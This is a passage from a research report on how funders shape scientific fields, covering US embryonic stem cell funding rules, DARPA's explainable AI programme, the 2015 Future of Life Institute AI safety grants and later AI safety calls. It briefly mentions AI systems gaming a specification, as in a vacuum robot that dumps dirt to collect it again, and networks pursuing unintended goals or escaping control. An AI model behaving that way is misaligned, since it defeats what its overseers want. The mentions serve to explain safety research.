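| Neighbouring papers | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

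All three comparisons show a shortfall in 2002 and 2003, so the early lag is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the comparison. Furman and colleagues put least trust in the last group, because scientists who gave up on human embryonic cells could move to mouse or adult ones. Their caution is reasonable, but such moves would have raised the American count in that group and made the gap look bigger, and the gap is actually smaller. This may be because the rule also set back laboratories that combined several kinds of stem cell, or because American scientists did unusually well in RNA interference. In the second case, the main estimate would be too high.

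### What citations miss

A paper can cite Thomson without using human embryonic cells, and a new line of work may cite none of the 16 core papers. Citation counts also exclude unpublished company research. Furman and colleagues add that their method would fail if scientists had stopped citing the core papers to avoid funders' attention, much as some firearm researchers removed the word "firearms" from their manuscripts. They report no sign that this happened.

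Studies that directly counted papers on human embryonic stem cells reached a different conclusion. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found 1,847 papers up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research. The study concluded that the rule had no significant overall effect after a brief early lag. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no lasting fall in America's relative output.

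The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Vakili counted only 42 papers on the cells in the five years after Thomson's, so even a severe lag in those years would barely change a total for the whole decade. Citations give a larger but less precise sample for the early period. The direct counts are better evidence that the damage did not last.

Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, divided the field by type of work. Between 1998–2001 and 2002–05, the American share of papers on deriving new lines fell from 25% to 14%, while its share rose from 25% to 32% in work on how the cells turn into other types and from 25% to 33% in medical applications. This pattern makes sense, since scientists could do the latter two kinds of work with lines that predated the cut-off. But the derivation figures rest on very few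 papers, and the percentages would fit counts as small as 2 out of 8 and 5 out of 36.

The 2001 cut-off must have affected derivation indirectly, because the Dickey-Wicker Amendment already barred federal funding for deriving new lines. After the cut-off, federally funded projects could not use new lines either, so American scientists had less reason to make them.

### Who replaced the federal money

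Private donors and companies responded first. Harvard University set up its Stem Cell Institute in 2004, and by 2006 it had about $50 million in donor support. Several other institutions, including Cornell, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, received pledges of more than $10 million each. Furman and colleagues think private funding for the field roughly matched public funding in the years after the rule, though they could find no precise total.

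State governments promised more money for stem cell research but took longer to provide it. In November 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow $3 billion for the research, but lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. New Jersey became the first state to award money for research projects, in December 2005, and Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and New York also started programmes. Vakili and colleagues cite a figure of $250 million in state support for 2007. NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research in the 2008 fiscal year.

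Vakili and colleagues link the end of the American lag to this state money. Furman and colleagues disagree about the timing, because little of the money had arrived when output began to recover in 2004. State money probably sustained the recovery rather than started it. Vakili and colleagues report that output followed similar paths in states that funded early and states that never did until about 2007, then rose in the early funders and fell in the states without funding. Some of that difference may reflect existing research strengths, since states with strong biology departments were more likely to start a programme.

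The third substitute was work abroad. Britain, Israel, Singapore and several other countries allowed research on new lines, so Americans could leave the ineligible part of a project to a partner there. In Furman's data, papers by purely American teams fell most, while those with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. Vakili and colleagues found that American stem cell scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. In a study that Vakili and colleagues quote, interviewees in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as a reason to enter the field.

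These substitutes were much easier to get at a famous university. The average shortfall was about 33% at the 25 top-ranked American universities and 46% elsewhere. By the end of the study, the top group had almost fully recovered, the rest only partly. Furman and colleagues' interviews suggest that the rule hurt most where scientists depended on federal grants and had no wealthy donors. Location also mattered, as California and Massachusetts came to dominate American work on the cells while Louisiana banned the use or destruction of embryos for research. Foreign partners were scarce at first because only a handful of laboratories in the world could keep the cells alive.

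The recovery of stem cell research is a poor guide to what happens when a funder excludes a less popular subject. Stem cells promised treatments for diabetes and Parkinson's disease, which appealed to donors, companies and voters, whereas firearm researchers had far fewer alternative funders after 1996. Because the studies count papers, they also leave out students who saw the rules in 2002 and chose another field.

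### The 2009 reversal and reprogrammed cells

President Barack Obama lifted the cut-off date in March 2009. Under NIH's new guidelines, scientists could use federal money to study newer lines that met the agency's ethical standards, and they no longer needed duplicate laboratories. Deriving a line still required non-federal money. Opponents sued, arguing that research on the cells could not be separated from the destruction of the embryo, and a court stopped the funding for about two weeks in 2010. An appeals court rejected the argument, and in January 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By then, NIH's registry listed 200 eligible lines.

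By then there was another source of similar cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University reported that adding four genes to mouse skin cells made some of them behave like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 his group and one at Wisconsin did the same with human skin cells. Biologists call these cells induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, and making them does not destroy embryos. Bush had ordered federal support for alternatives of this kind in June 2007, too late to have contributed much to the discovery.

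Some opponents of embryo research declared the debate over. Many scientists replied that they still needed embryonic cells to check whether the reprogrammed (iPS) cells were equivalent, and that the viruses used to insert the genes might cause cancer. NIH (2026) reports that its support for research on human embryonic stem cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while its support for human iPS cell research has kept rising. Embryonic stem cell research survived eight years of partial exclusion and gained several independent funders, but it is now perhaps better described as one branch of a larger field than as a field of its own.

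The 2009 arrangements lasted through 2025. On 23 January 2026, a day after it stopped funding research on fetal tissue from elective abortions, NIH paused the approval of new embryonic lines and asked the public where other cells could replace them. Scientists may still use the 503 lines already on the registry, more than 200 of which carry mutations associated with disease. NIH pointed out that researchers were submitting fewer lines and that it had approved none since December 2023. In NIH's press release, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spoke of moving beyond "practices becoming obsolete".

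Scientists may be submitting fewer lines because they have lost interest in the cells, or because 503 lines are enough for most purposes. Neither is a strong reason to refuse the few new lines that scientists still want to add. FASEB (2026), a coalition of 20 American scientific societies, asked NIH to resume its reviews. The International Society for Stem Cell Research objected that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", because federal money already cannot pay for deriving lines (Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*).

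While it lasts, the pause acts as a new cut-off date. It is much less restrictive than the 2001 cut-off because many more lines are eligible and iPS cells can be used for some of the same research. NIH stopped taking comments on 24 April 2026, and its registry still carried the notice of the pause in June.

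## DARPA's explainable AI programme

In August 2016 DARPA invited proposals for machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions to users. The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021 and funded eleven development teams and one team that studied the psychology of explanation. Its name, explainable AI or XAI, became the usual term for a research field that now produces thousands of papers a year. The field also had other causes. Most of its papers omit the user tests that DARPA required.

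### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's broad agency announcement *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) presents the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so a system could justify an answer by listing its steps. But these systems were expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. Machine-learning systems learn their own internal representations from data, which makes them more effective but harder to explain. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain. One of DARPA's example users is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to follow up, when many are false alarms.

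The announcement had two technical areas. In the first, teams had to build a complete system, consisting of a model and an interface that explained its decisions. DARPA suggested three strategies and was open to others:

- Deep explanation: change a neural network so that its parts are easier to describe, or train a second network to produce explanations.
- Interpretable models: use models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules.
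- Model induction: treat an existing model as a black box, observe how its outputs change with its inputs, and build a simpler model that approximates it.

In the second area, a team would summarise psychological theories of explanation and build a computer model to predict which explanations would work.

DARPA required tests in which users carried out a task with the help of the system's decisions and explanations, while a government evaluator measured the model's accuracy and whether the explanations helped. The teams would use their own test problems for the first 18 months. For the next 30, they would all work on common ones, much as DARPA's speech groups had. This part of the plan seems to have become less strict. David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha, who led the evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory, wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*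 (2019) that the developers and the evaluator would select the later test problems.

### The clause against small improvements

The announcement excluded research that "primarily results in evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice". This is reasonable for an agency that exists to look for breakthroughs, but it can push a field towards novelty. Suppose ten methods of explanation already exist and nobody knows which help users. A researcher could propose to compare the ten or to invent an eleventh. The comparison might be more useful, but a reviewer could easily reject it as evolutionary. If every team therefore proposes a new method, researchers will develop methods faster than they find out which ones work. The exclusion also gives researchers a reason to describe modest changes as revolutionary.

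The rest of the announcement reinforced the clause. Every team in the first technical area had to build its own prototype. Only the government evaluator was to test other people's systems, and DARPA did not accept bids for that role.

The literature is consistent with this. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of papers from leading AI conferences, found about 300 that introduced an explanation method and only 49 that applied or evaluated methods without introducing one. The clause is unlikely to be the main reason, because conference reviewers also like new methods and many of the papers probably had no DARPA money. The number of papers that applied or evaluated existing methods also rose substantially in 2019 and 2020, while the programme was running.

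DARPA also paid to have existing psychological research "summarized and consolidated", and it required the teams to deliver software that others could reuse.

### Naming the parts of a network

One funded team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and including researchers from MIT, tried to match individual units in a neural network with things people can name. One method is to run thousands of pictures through the network and compare the areas where a unit responds strongly with areas that people have outlined and labelled. A unit that responds mostly inside outlined wheels gets the label "wheel".

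In the invented example below, a network classifies a picture as showing a bicycle or not. Each unit's contribution is its activity multiplied by its weight. The weight is how strongly that unit's activity counts as evidence for a bicycle.

| Unit's label | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Handlebars | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| None found | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
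| Fur | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The wheel and handlebar units contribute 3.0 of the total of 4.3. The system shows the user the explanation that the object is a bicycle because it has wheels and handlebars.

The sentence is accurate but incomplete, because the unlabelled unit contributed more than the handlebars did. If that unit responds to cycle lanes, the network may mistake a scooter in a cycle lane for a bicycle, and the user could not tell this from the explanation. The labels can also mislead. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes how a single unit can respond to several unrelated things, in which case "wheel" would cover only part of what the unit does.

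### When explanations helped

To find out whether explanations helped, the programme planned to compare four conditions: the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. The conditions with partial or no explanations matter because the new system might beat the standard one simply by being more accurate.

Early reports were encouraging. According to Gunning and Aha, a Rutgers University team explained a model by showing people a few well-chosen examples from its data, which helped them reason about the model more accurately. A team at SRI International also reported that its explanations substantially improved users' performance.

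Later results were more mixed. A team at Oregon State University tested two kinds of explanation for a game-playing system. One highlighted what the system was paying attention to, and the other showed the rewards it predicted for each action. The team tried four configurations of the two, and none was clearly best.

Gunning and three colleagues reviewed the programme in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective* (2021). The teams' studies involved about 12,700 participants, most of whom took part without supervision, for example online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of understanding an explanation sometimes made performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong.

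A developer could therefore get a good score for an explanation that slows users down, if the only question is whether they like it. The retrospective is the programme's own account, but its managers had little reason to invent the disappointing findings.

### The name spread further than the tests

Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso used the term "explainable AI" in 2004, before DARPA's programme began, in a paper that DARPA's announcement cites. Gunning and Aha explain that DARPA preferred "explainable" to words such as "interpretable" and "transparent" because it wanted to emphasise human understanding and the psychology of explanation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), citing an earlier survey, reports that the term became popular among researchers after DARPA took it up.

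DARPA could require its contractors to test their explanations on users, but other researchers could call their work "explainable AI" without doing so. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI for phrases such as "user evaluation". Only 253 papers matched, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, included tests of their explanations on people.

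The search probably missed many studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers in healthcare alone, and in the survey of conference papers, about one in five involved users. But Suh and colleagues point out that even ten times as many tests would bring the share to only 7%. Some of the 128 tests were also poor. Many used students instead of the doctors or pilots the system was meant for, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part.

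Unlike DARPA's speech tests, user tests did not give outside groups free data or an automatic score, and testing whether an explanation helps doctors requires doctors to take part.

### Did the programme make the field?

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for DARPA's term and for an older one.

| Year | "Explainable artificial intelligence" | "Interpretable machine learning" |
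|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 4 |
| 2018 | 22 | At most 33 |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 960 |

DARPA's term was rare before the programme and overtook the older term afterwards, which fits the view that the agency popularised it. But use of the older term also grew about 30-fold between 2018 and 2024, so much of the growth was probably not due to the new name. The comparison is imperfect because DARPA also funded interpretable models and many papers use both terms.

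Counts also depend heavily on the search. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "machine learning" and "interpretable" and found 8,097 papers for 2025. They also write that "explainable" has been the more common term since 2022, which seems inconsistent with their own figures.

Some of the growth began too early for DARPA to have caused it. In *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers and found that the field had one of its biggest expansions outside computer science in 2016, before DARPA had funded any team. The computer science paper cited most often in the field was Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's 2016 article on LIME, a method of model induction. DARPA's announcement had cited it as an example of what the agency wanted.

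Deep learning is a more likely main cause. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, attributes the upturn in research mainly to the spread of deep learning. Demand for explanations would have grown without DARPA's programme, as hospitals, banks and armies considered using systems that nobody could understand. One suggested influence on the programme is the first round of AI safety grants, awarded in 2015.

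European data protection law is a third possible cause. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, four months before DARPA's announcement, and it took effect in May 2018. Many researchers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Lawyers dispute how far any such right goes, according to *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), but *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) notes that researchers have repeatedly used it to justify their designs. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions both DARPA and the GDPR in its account of the field's growth.

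The timing does not distinguish the programme's effect from the law's, because the law took effect in 2018, just as the programme's first papers were appearing. DARPA probably gave an expanding area a common name, some standing and its first large block of money, but the area would probably have expanded anyway.

### Rudin and Adebayo on unfaithful explanations

Two early criticisms concerned explanations produced after the fact for a model that nobody can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not rely on such explanations for high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment. She reasoned that if an explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which.

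Rudin recommended models that are interpretable from the start, and denied that they are generally less accurate. One example was a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as a proprietary system used in American courts. DARPA's announcement described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. But interpretable models were also one of DARPA's three strategies, and its example of this strategy was a paper on rule lists that Rudin had co-written.

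Rudin's case is strongest for data in tables, where each column already means something. Her argument is harder to apply to images and language, since a short list of rules cannot work directly on pixels. Her article is nonetheless the second most cited of the 1,521 publications analysed in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026).

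In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, working back layer by layer from the output, and drew the maps again. A faithful map should change drastically, because randomizing the weights erases what the network learned. Maps from some popular methods barely changed. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which looked convincing because people would expect a bird detector to respond to the edges of a bird.

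Other methods passed, including Grad-CAM, which Raytheon BBN's team used. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it describes the model's reasoning correctly. The exclusion clause made such tests difficult to propose because they checked existing methods and did not build a new system.

Some researchers still want to move beyond explanations of this kind. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for an "overdue paradigm shift" and cites a 2025 article arguing that the future of human-centred explanation does not lie in explanations produced after the fact.

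### Maturity

Explainable AI has kept growing without DARPA, its first major funder. The number of papers using the term more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, after DARPA's programme had ended, so other funders must be paying for most of the work. Britain and Germany are among the leading contributors in Shrinivasa's data, which also suggests several independent sources of money. There is less evidence about training and jobs. Many of the researchers seem to hold posts in established subjects such as computer science, medicine and engineering, and it is unclear how many jobs depend on explainable AI itself.

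Major AI conferences were holding workshops on explainable AI by 2019, and Aha helped to organise one. Jacovi found that researchers were converging on common terms, though they still published in many venues with little exchange between them. They have no agreed measure of a good explanation. In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, published by the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) describe the field's instability as more than a technical failure. They argue that one function of the field is to absorb outside criticism of AI and make the technology easier to accept. That may explain why institutions tolerate loose standards, though the difficulty of measuring explanations could also be the reason.

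People outside explainable AI use the field's ideas. The software company SAP gives its designers guidelines, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that include a scale for judging whether users trust a system too much or too little. In Jacovi's collection, papers on explainable AI in biology, engineering and law were the most likely to influence work outside the field, while those in psychology and philosophy mostly influenced other papers on explainable AI.

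A newer line of work, mechanistic interpretability, studies a neural network's internal parts to try to recover the algorithms it has learned. This is close to DARPA's deep explanation strategy, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that it developed separately and that much of its early research appeared on blogs and forums. When its researchers began to publish in academic venues, specialists in language models complained that these researchers were rediscovering existing methods.

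## The first AI safety grant competition, 2015

A year before DARPA asked for explainable AI, a much smaller funder, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), held the first grant competition for AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want without causing serious harm. FLI, a volunteer-run charity in Boston, had received $10 million from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In July 2015 it announced 37 winning projects. Several of the winning researchers became leading figures in the field, though many had been interested in the subject before there was any money for it. FLI's only co-funder, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later worried that some of the others had relabelled their usual research as AI safety.

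### From a conference to a call

The competition grew out of a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, law, the arrival of human-level AI, and whether AI might rapidly improve itself beyond human control. The founders of the AI company DeepMind helped organise the conference, along with researchers from Google, Microsoft and several universities, and Musk was one of the speakers. On 15 January, CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that had supported the conference, announced Musk's gift.

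FLI published a list of research priorities alongside its request for proposals (RFP), and the people at the conference had contributed to the list. The final version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), reports that more than 8,000 people had signed an open letter supporting it. The paper separates two ways of making a system safe. Verification means proving that the system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure that those requirements describe what people want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again, which would meet the requirement but leave the floor dirty.

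At least 14 of the 37 people who later led funded projects appear in the conference's photograph or list of participants, so more than a third of the winners had shown an interest in AI safety before Musk offered any money. The overlap doesn't prove favouritism, since few people worked on the subject and FLI used outside reviewers.

### What FLI invited and ruled out

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years in computer science, law, ethics, economics and education, and for research centres on AI policy. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted to attract newcomers.

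The call and the accompanying Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of questions and answers, excluded several kinds of work:

- Research with the usual aim of making AI more capable.
- Projects that would be good candidates for money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA or a company, although FLI accepted that there would be some overlap.
- Existing research recast to fit the call, which FLI called "fishing for money".
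- Expensive equipment and computing facilities.

The first exclusion is hard to apply, because a more reliable system is usually also more useful. Fuxin Li won a grant to estimate how far a neural network's answers could be trusted, which could help a robot avoid dangerous moves. The project also aimed to automate more of the training, which would help anyone trying to build a more capable network.

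The second exclusion came from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two of FLI's founders, had launched in 2006 to support speculative physics. That year, Aguirre wrote in *The Foundational Questions Institute (Anthony Aguirre)* that it would pay for research that "would otherwise go unperformed", and the AI call used the same phrase. FQxI's *FAQs* also have the same test of impact per dollar and the same 15% limit on overheads as the AI call, and an almost identical sentence about proposals that would not suit the NSF.

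The rule may not have excluded much in physics. In *Foundational Questioners Announced*, the physicist Sean Carroll thought that almost all of FQxI's first winners could have got government money, though perhaps with more difficulty. There was a similar doubt about the AI grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why Open Philanthropy contributed, considers it fairly likely that some winners would have found other funding.

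### Choosing 37 projects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first asked for only a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March, then invited selected applicants to send a full proposal by 17 May. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, puts the number of applicants at nearly 300, while the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) says it was over 300. The winners were to share about $7 million, although FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million.

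Open Philanthropy read the first-round proposals and decided that $6 million would not cover all the good ones. In about May it promised at least $1 million, and it eventually gave $1,186,000. Its money also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which FLI had to spend evenly over three years at $2 million a year. If FLI had committed $2 million for the first year, including $300,000 for one-year projects, it would have needed only $1.7 million in each of the next two years, and $600,000 of the gift would have gone unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant could pay for the short projects, and its staff also helped applicants spread their budgets over three years.

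Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and ten did. According to Open Philanthropy, those ten would probably not have advanced without his support. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected another four, and the remaining two either lost or withdrew. His advocacy may therefore account for about a tenth of the winning projects.

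Open Philanthropy takes the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence helped, since the proposals also survived the second round. That inference is reasonable, but the second round was not an independent check, because Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the final selection meeting and its money determined how many proposals could win. Judging whether Amodei's choices did better than average would also require the success rate of the other second-round proposals.

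The final split of the money differed from the Future of Life Institute's rough expectations. The institute had planned to spend about 15% on education, but the four conference and education grants listed in its *$11M AI safety research program launched* total $448,807, or about 6%. One centre for AI policy, led by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, received $1.5 million.

Deep learning, the basis of today's leading AI systems, was also under-represented. Only two of the project summaries, by Li and Kaj Sotala, are mainly about it. GiveWell suggests that low budgets may have contributed. It notes that FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between rounds. The refusal to pay for computing facilities probably contributed too.

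### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants after the projects had been running for a year and a half. Most of the judgements came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI to run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. It sorted the projects roughly as follows:

| Projects | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
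| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 | On policy and strategy; at least some would probably have happened anyway |
| 8 | By people in the effective altruism movement, who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway |
| 2 | Training in reasoning skills, which Open Philanthropy later funded itself |

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The groups add up to 29, so at least eight of the 37 projects are missing from the list. Dewey had low confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

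FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy offered these numbers as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety. They are less useful for judging what the grants added, because academics publish papers and go to workshops without such grants too.

About eight projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded the eight without its grant, but by the time of the review it thought FLI might have funded some of them by cutting the other grants.

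### Relabelled or redirected?

The review also reports that Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about projects that nominally addressed AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. The review does not name any of these projects or estimate how many there were.

FLI had tried to prevent applicants from relabelling existing projects. They had to explain how the proposed project fitted into their current research and list all their other grants, including pending ones. FLI also warned that it would not renew a grant if it later found that the project had been relabelled. But the grants were too small to give an established researcher much reason to change direction. Many paid about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. With roughly a one-in-eight chance of winning, the expected value of applying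 for such a grant was only about $7,500 a year. Myers's findings on how much money it takes to get researchers to change topics suggest that this would have redirected few professors, though it could have mattered more to a student.

It is hard to tell from the project summaries whether applicants were relabelling existing work. André Platzer proposed to extend KeYmaera, a verification tool he had already used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to systems that rely more heavily on AI. Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, said that his grant would "launch work" on how AI should behave in situations its designers never anticipated. Platzer's project sounds more like a continuation of old work, but the call had specifically asked for verification, and adapting a proven tool may be a quick way to get useful results. Dietterich, like any applicant, had a reason to emphasise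 what was new.

Funded work that would have happened anyway has also not necessarily been relabelled to fit the call. *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's list of conference participants, shows that Benja Fallenstein was already doing mathematical research on "Friendly AI", an older name for much the same subject. Fallenstein's winning project continued that research. The grant did not redirect Fallenstein, but it paid for AI safety research, which is what the institute wanted.

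Evaluators therefore need to check whether a project was really about safety and whether it would have happened without the grant. For the first, specialists could read the resulting papers without knowing who had paid for them and judge whether each one tackled an open problem in controlling AI or making it reliable. Comparing what grantees cited before and during the grant, as Madsen and Nielsen did, would also help, but it might not distinguish a relabelled project from an honest extension like Platzer's, since both could cite much the same work as before.

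The best evidence on whether the winners would have done their projects without the grants would come from the roughly 260 applicants who lost. If many of them carried out their projects anyway, the winners probably would have too. The fairest comparison would be between the eight or so projects that were funded only because of Open Philanthropy's money and the proposals that narrowly missed funding, although with so few projects, only a large difference would be detectable. The rejected proposals are confidential, so FLI or its funders would have to do this research themselves or share the proposals with researchers.

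### Similar wording in a government letter

In August 2015, eight weeks after FLI announced its winners, the NSF invited proposals on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. Its *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) called for research to make sure that such systems "behave as intended", including after deployment. FLI had also asked how to prevent unwanted behaviour and how people could keep control of a running system. But the NSF left out law, economics, human values and AI more capable than people.

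Open Philanthropy believes there was a connection through Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the research priorities and won one of the grants. Its understanding is that an NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and that Russell argued for language similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy does not know whether the grant competition also led the official to contact him. If the open letter was enough, the NSF might have issued the same invitation without FLI's grants.

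The two funders may also have drawn on the same ideas. Dietterich's FLI project was about systems that diagnose their own failures, one of the NSF's five topics. The NSF also attributed its letter to growing interest among researchers. The evidence is much weaker than for FQxI's influence on FLI, where the same people ran both organisations and reused whole sentences.

Whatever its origin, the letter probably had a limited effect. The NSF described it as "neither a special competition nor a new program", and proposals had to compete with all others for the existing budget. It was closer to NIH's highlighted topics than to a targeted call. Open Philanthropy suspected that the interest around FLI's competition had also influenced DARPA's explainable AI programme, but had no specific evidence.

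### Who stayed

Russell is the clearest case of a senior academic who stayed in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave him $342,727 to study how AI systems could learn what people want by observing them, according to its *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. Open Philanthropy then recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a new centre at Berkeley led by Russell. That was about 16 times the FLI grant, so it is hard to credit FLI with keeping him in the field.

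Several younger winners also stayed in the field. Paul Christiano and Owain Evans were doctoral students when they attended the Puerto Rico conference. At OpenAI, Christiano helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. Evans founded the research group Truthful AI. Jacob Steinhardt, whose grant paid for a summer programme for gifted school pupils, became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. Evans may be the best example of someone the grant helped redirect, because his conference biography mentions cognitive science and programming tools but not AI safety. However, he attended the conference before the call existed.

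Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which hosted the largest project, closed in 2024.

These are some of the best-known winners, so they probably make the competition look better at keeping people in the field than it was. A fair count would follow all 37 project leaders and the students they hired. The competition also brought in a lasting funder, Open Philanthropy, which later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to run a further call for technical research, and went on to issue its own calls.

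## Calls for AI safety research, 2021 to 2026

After the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy began to issue calls for AI safety research itself. Its 2025 call offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. NSF, the British government, several charities and two AI companies also invited proposals between 2021 and 2026. They defined the scope of the subject very differently, and only some stated what they would not fund. The others steered applicants by ranking topics or limiting who could apply.

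### Deep learning only

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for projects on deep learning, which few of the 2015 winners had covered. Beckstead and Bergal, who explained the reasoning for the call, focused on large neural networks trained on human evaluators' judgements. People may give poor feedback on work they cannot easily judge, and a network that behaves well in training may pursue a different goal in a new situation.

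Open Philanthropy's call covered four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out how a network reaches its answers), and making AI truthful and honest. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy had posted an incomplete draft for comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field, but warned that it was unlikely to add or remove directions at that stage.

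*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), published by Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner, Good Ventures, lists 24 recipients of awards totaling $16.6 million. Eight worked on truthfulness, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risk and one on something else. Although anyone could apply, 23 of the 24 were at universities or academic institutes. The list does not show whether few applicants proposed to measure risks or whether reviewers rejected such proposals.

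### NSF's written exclusions

In 2015 NSF had invited proposals on AI systems that monitor themselves, but with no new money. In February 2023 it set aside $20 million for research on safe "learning-enabled systems", meaning any system with machine learning inside it. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme. The call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), ruled out four kinds of proposal:

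- Applying existing machine-learning methods without dealing with safety characteristics such as robustness.
- Studying learning-enabled systems without also studying their safety.
- Making a system safer mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy.
- Securing systems against adversaries.

Applicants had to define end-to-end safety for their system in plain English, list the assumptions about its surroundings on which that safety depended, and explain how they would test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four labelled sections. Only American universities and non-profit organisations could apply. Open Philanthropy could read the proposals and the anonymous reviews, but NSF ran the review and chose the winners.

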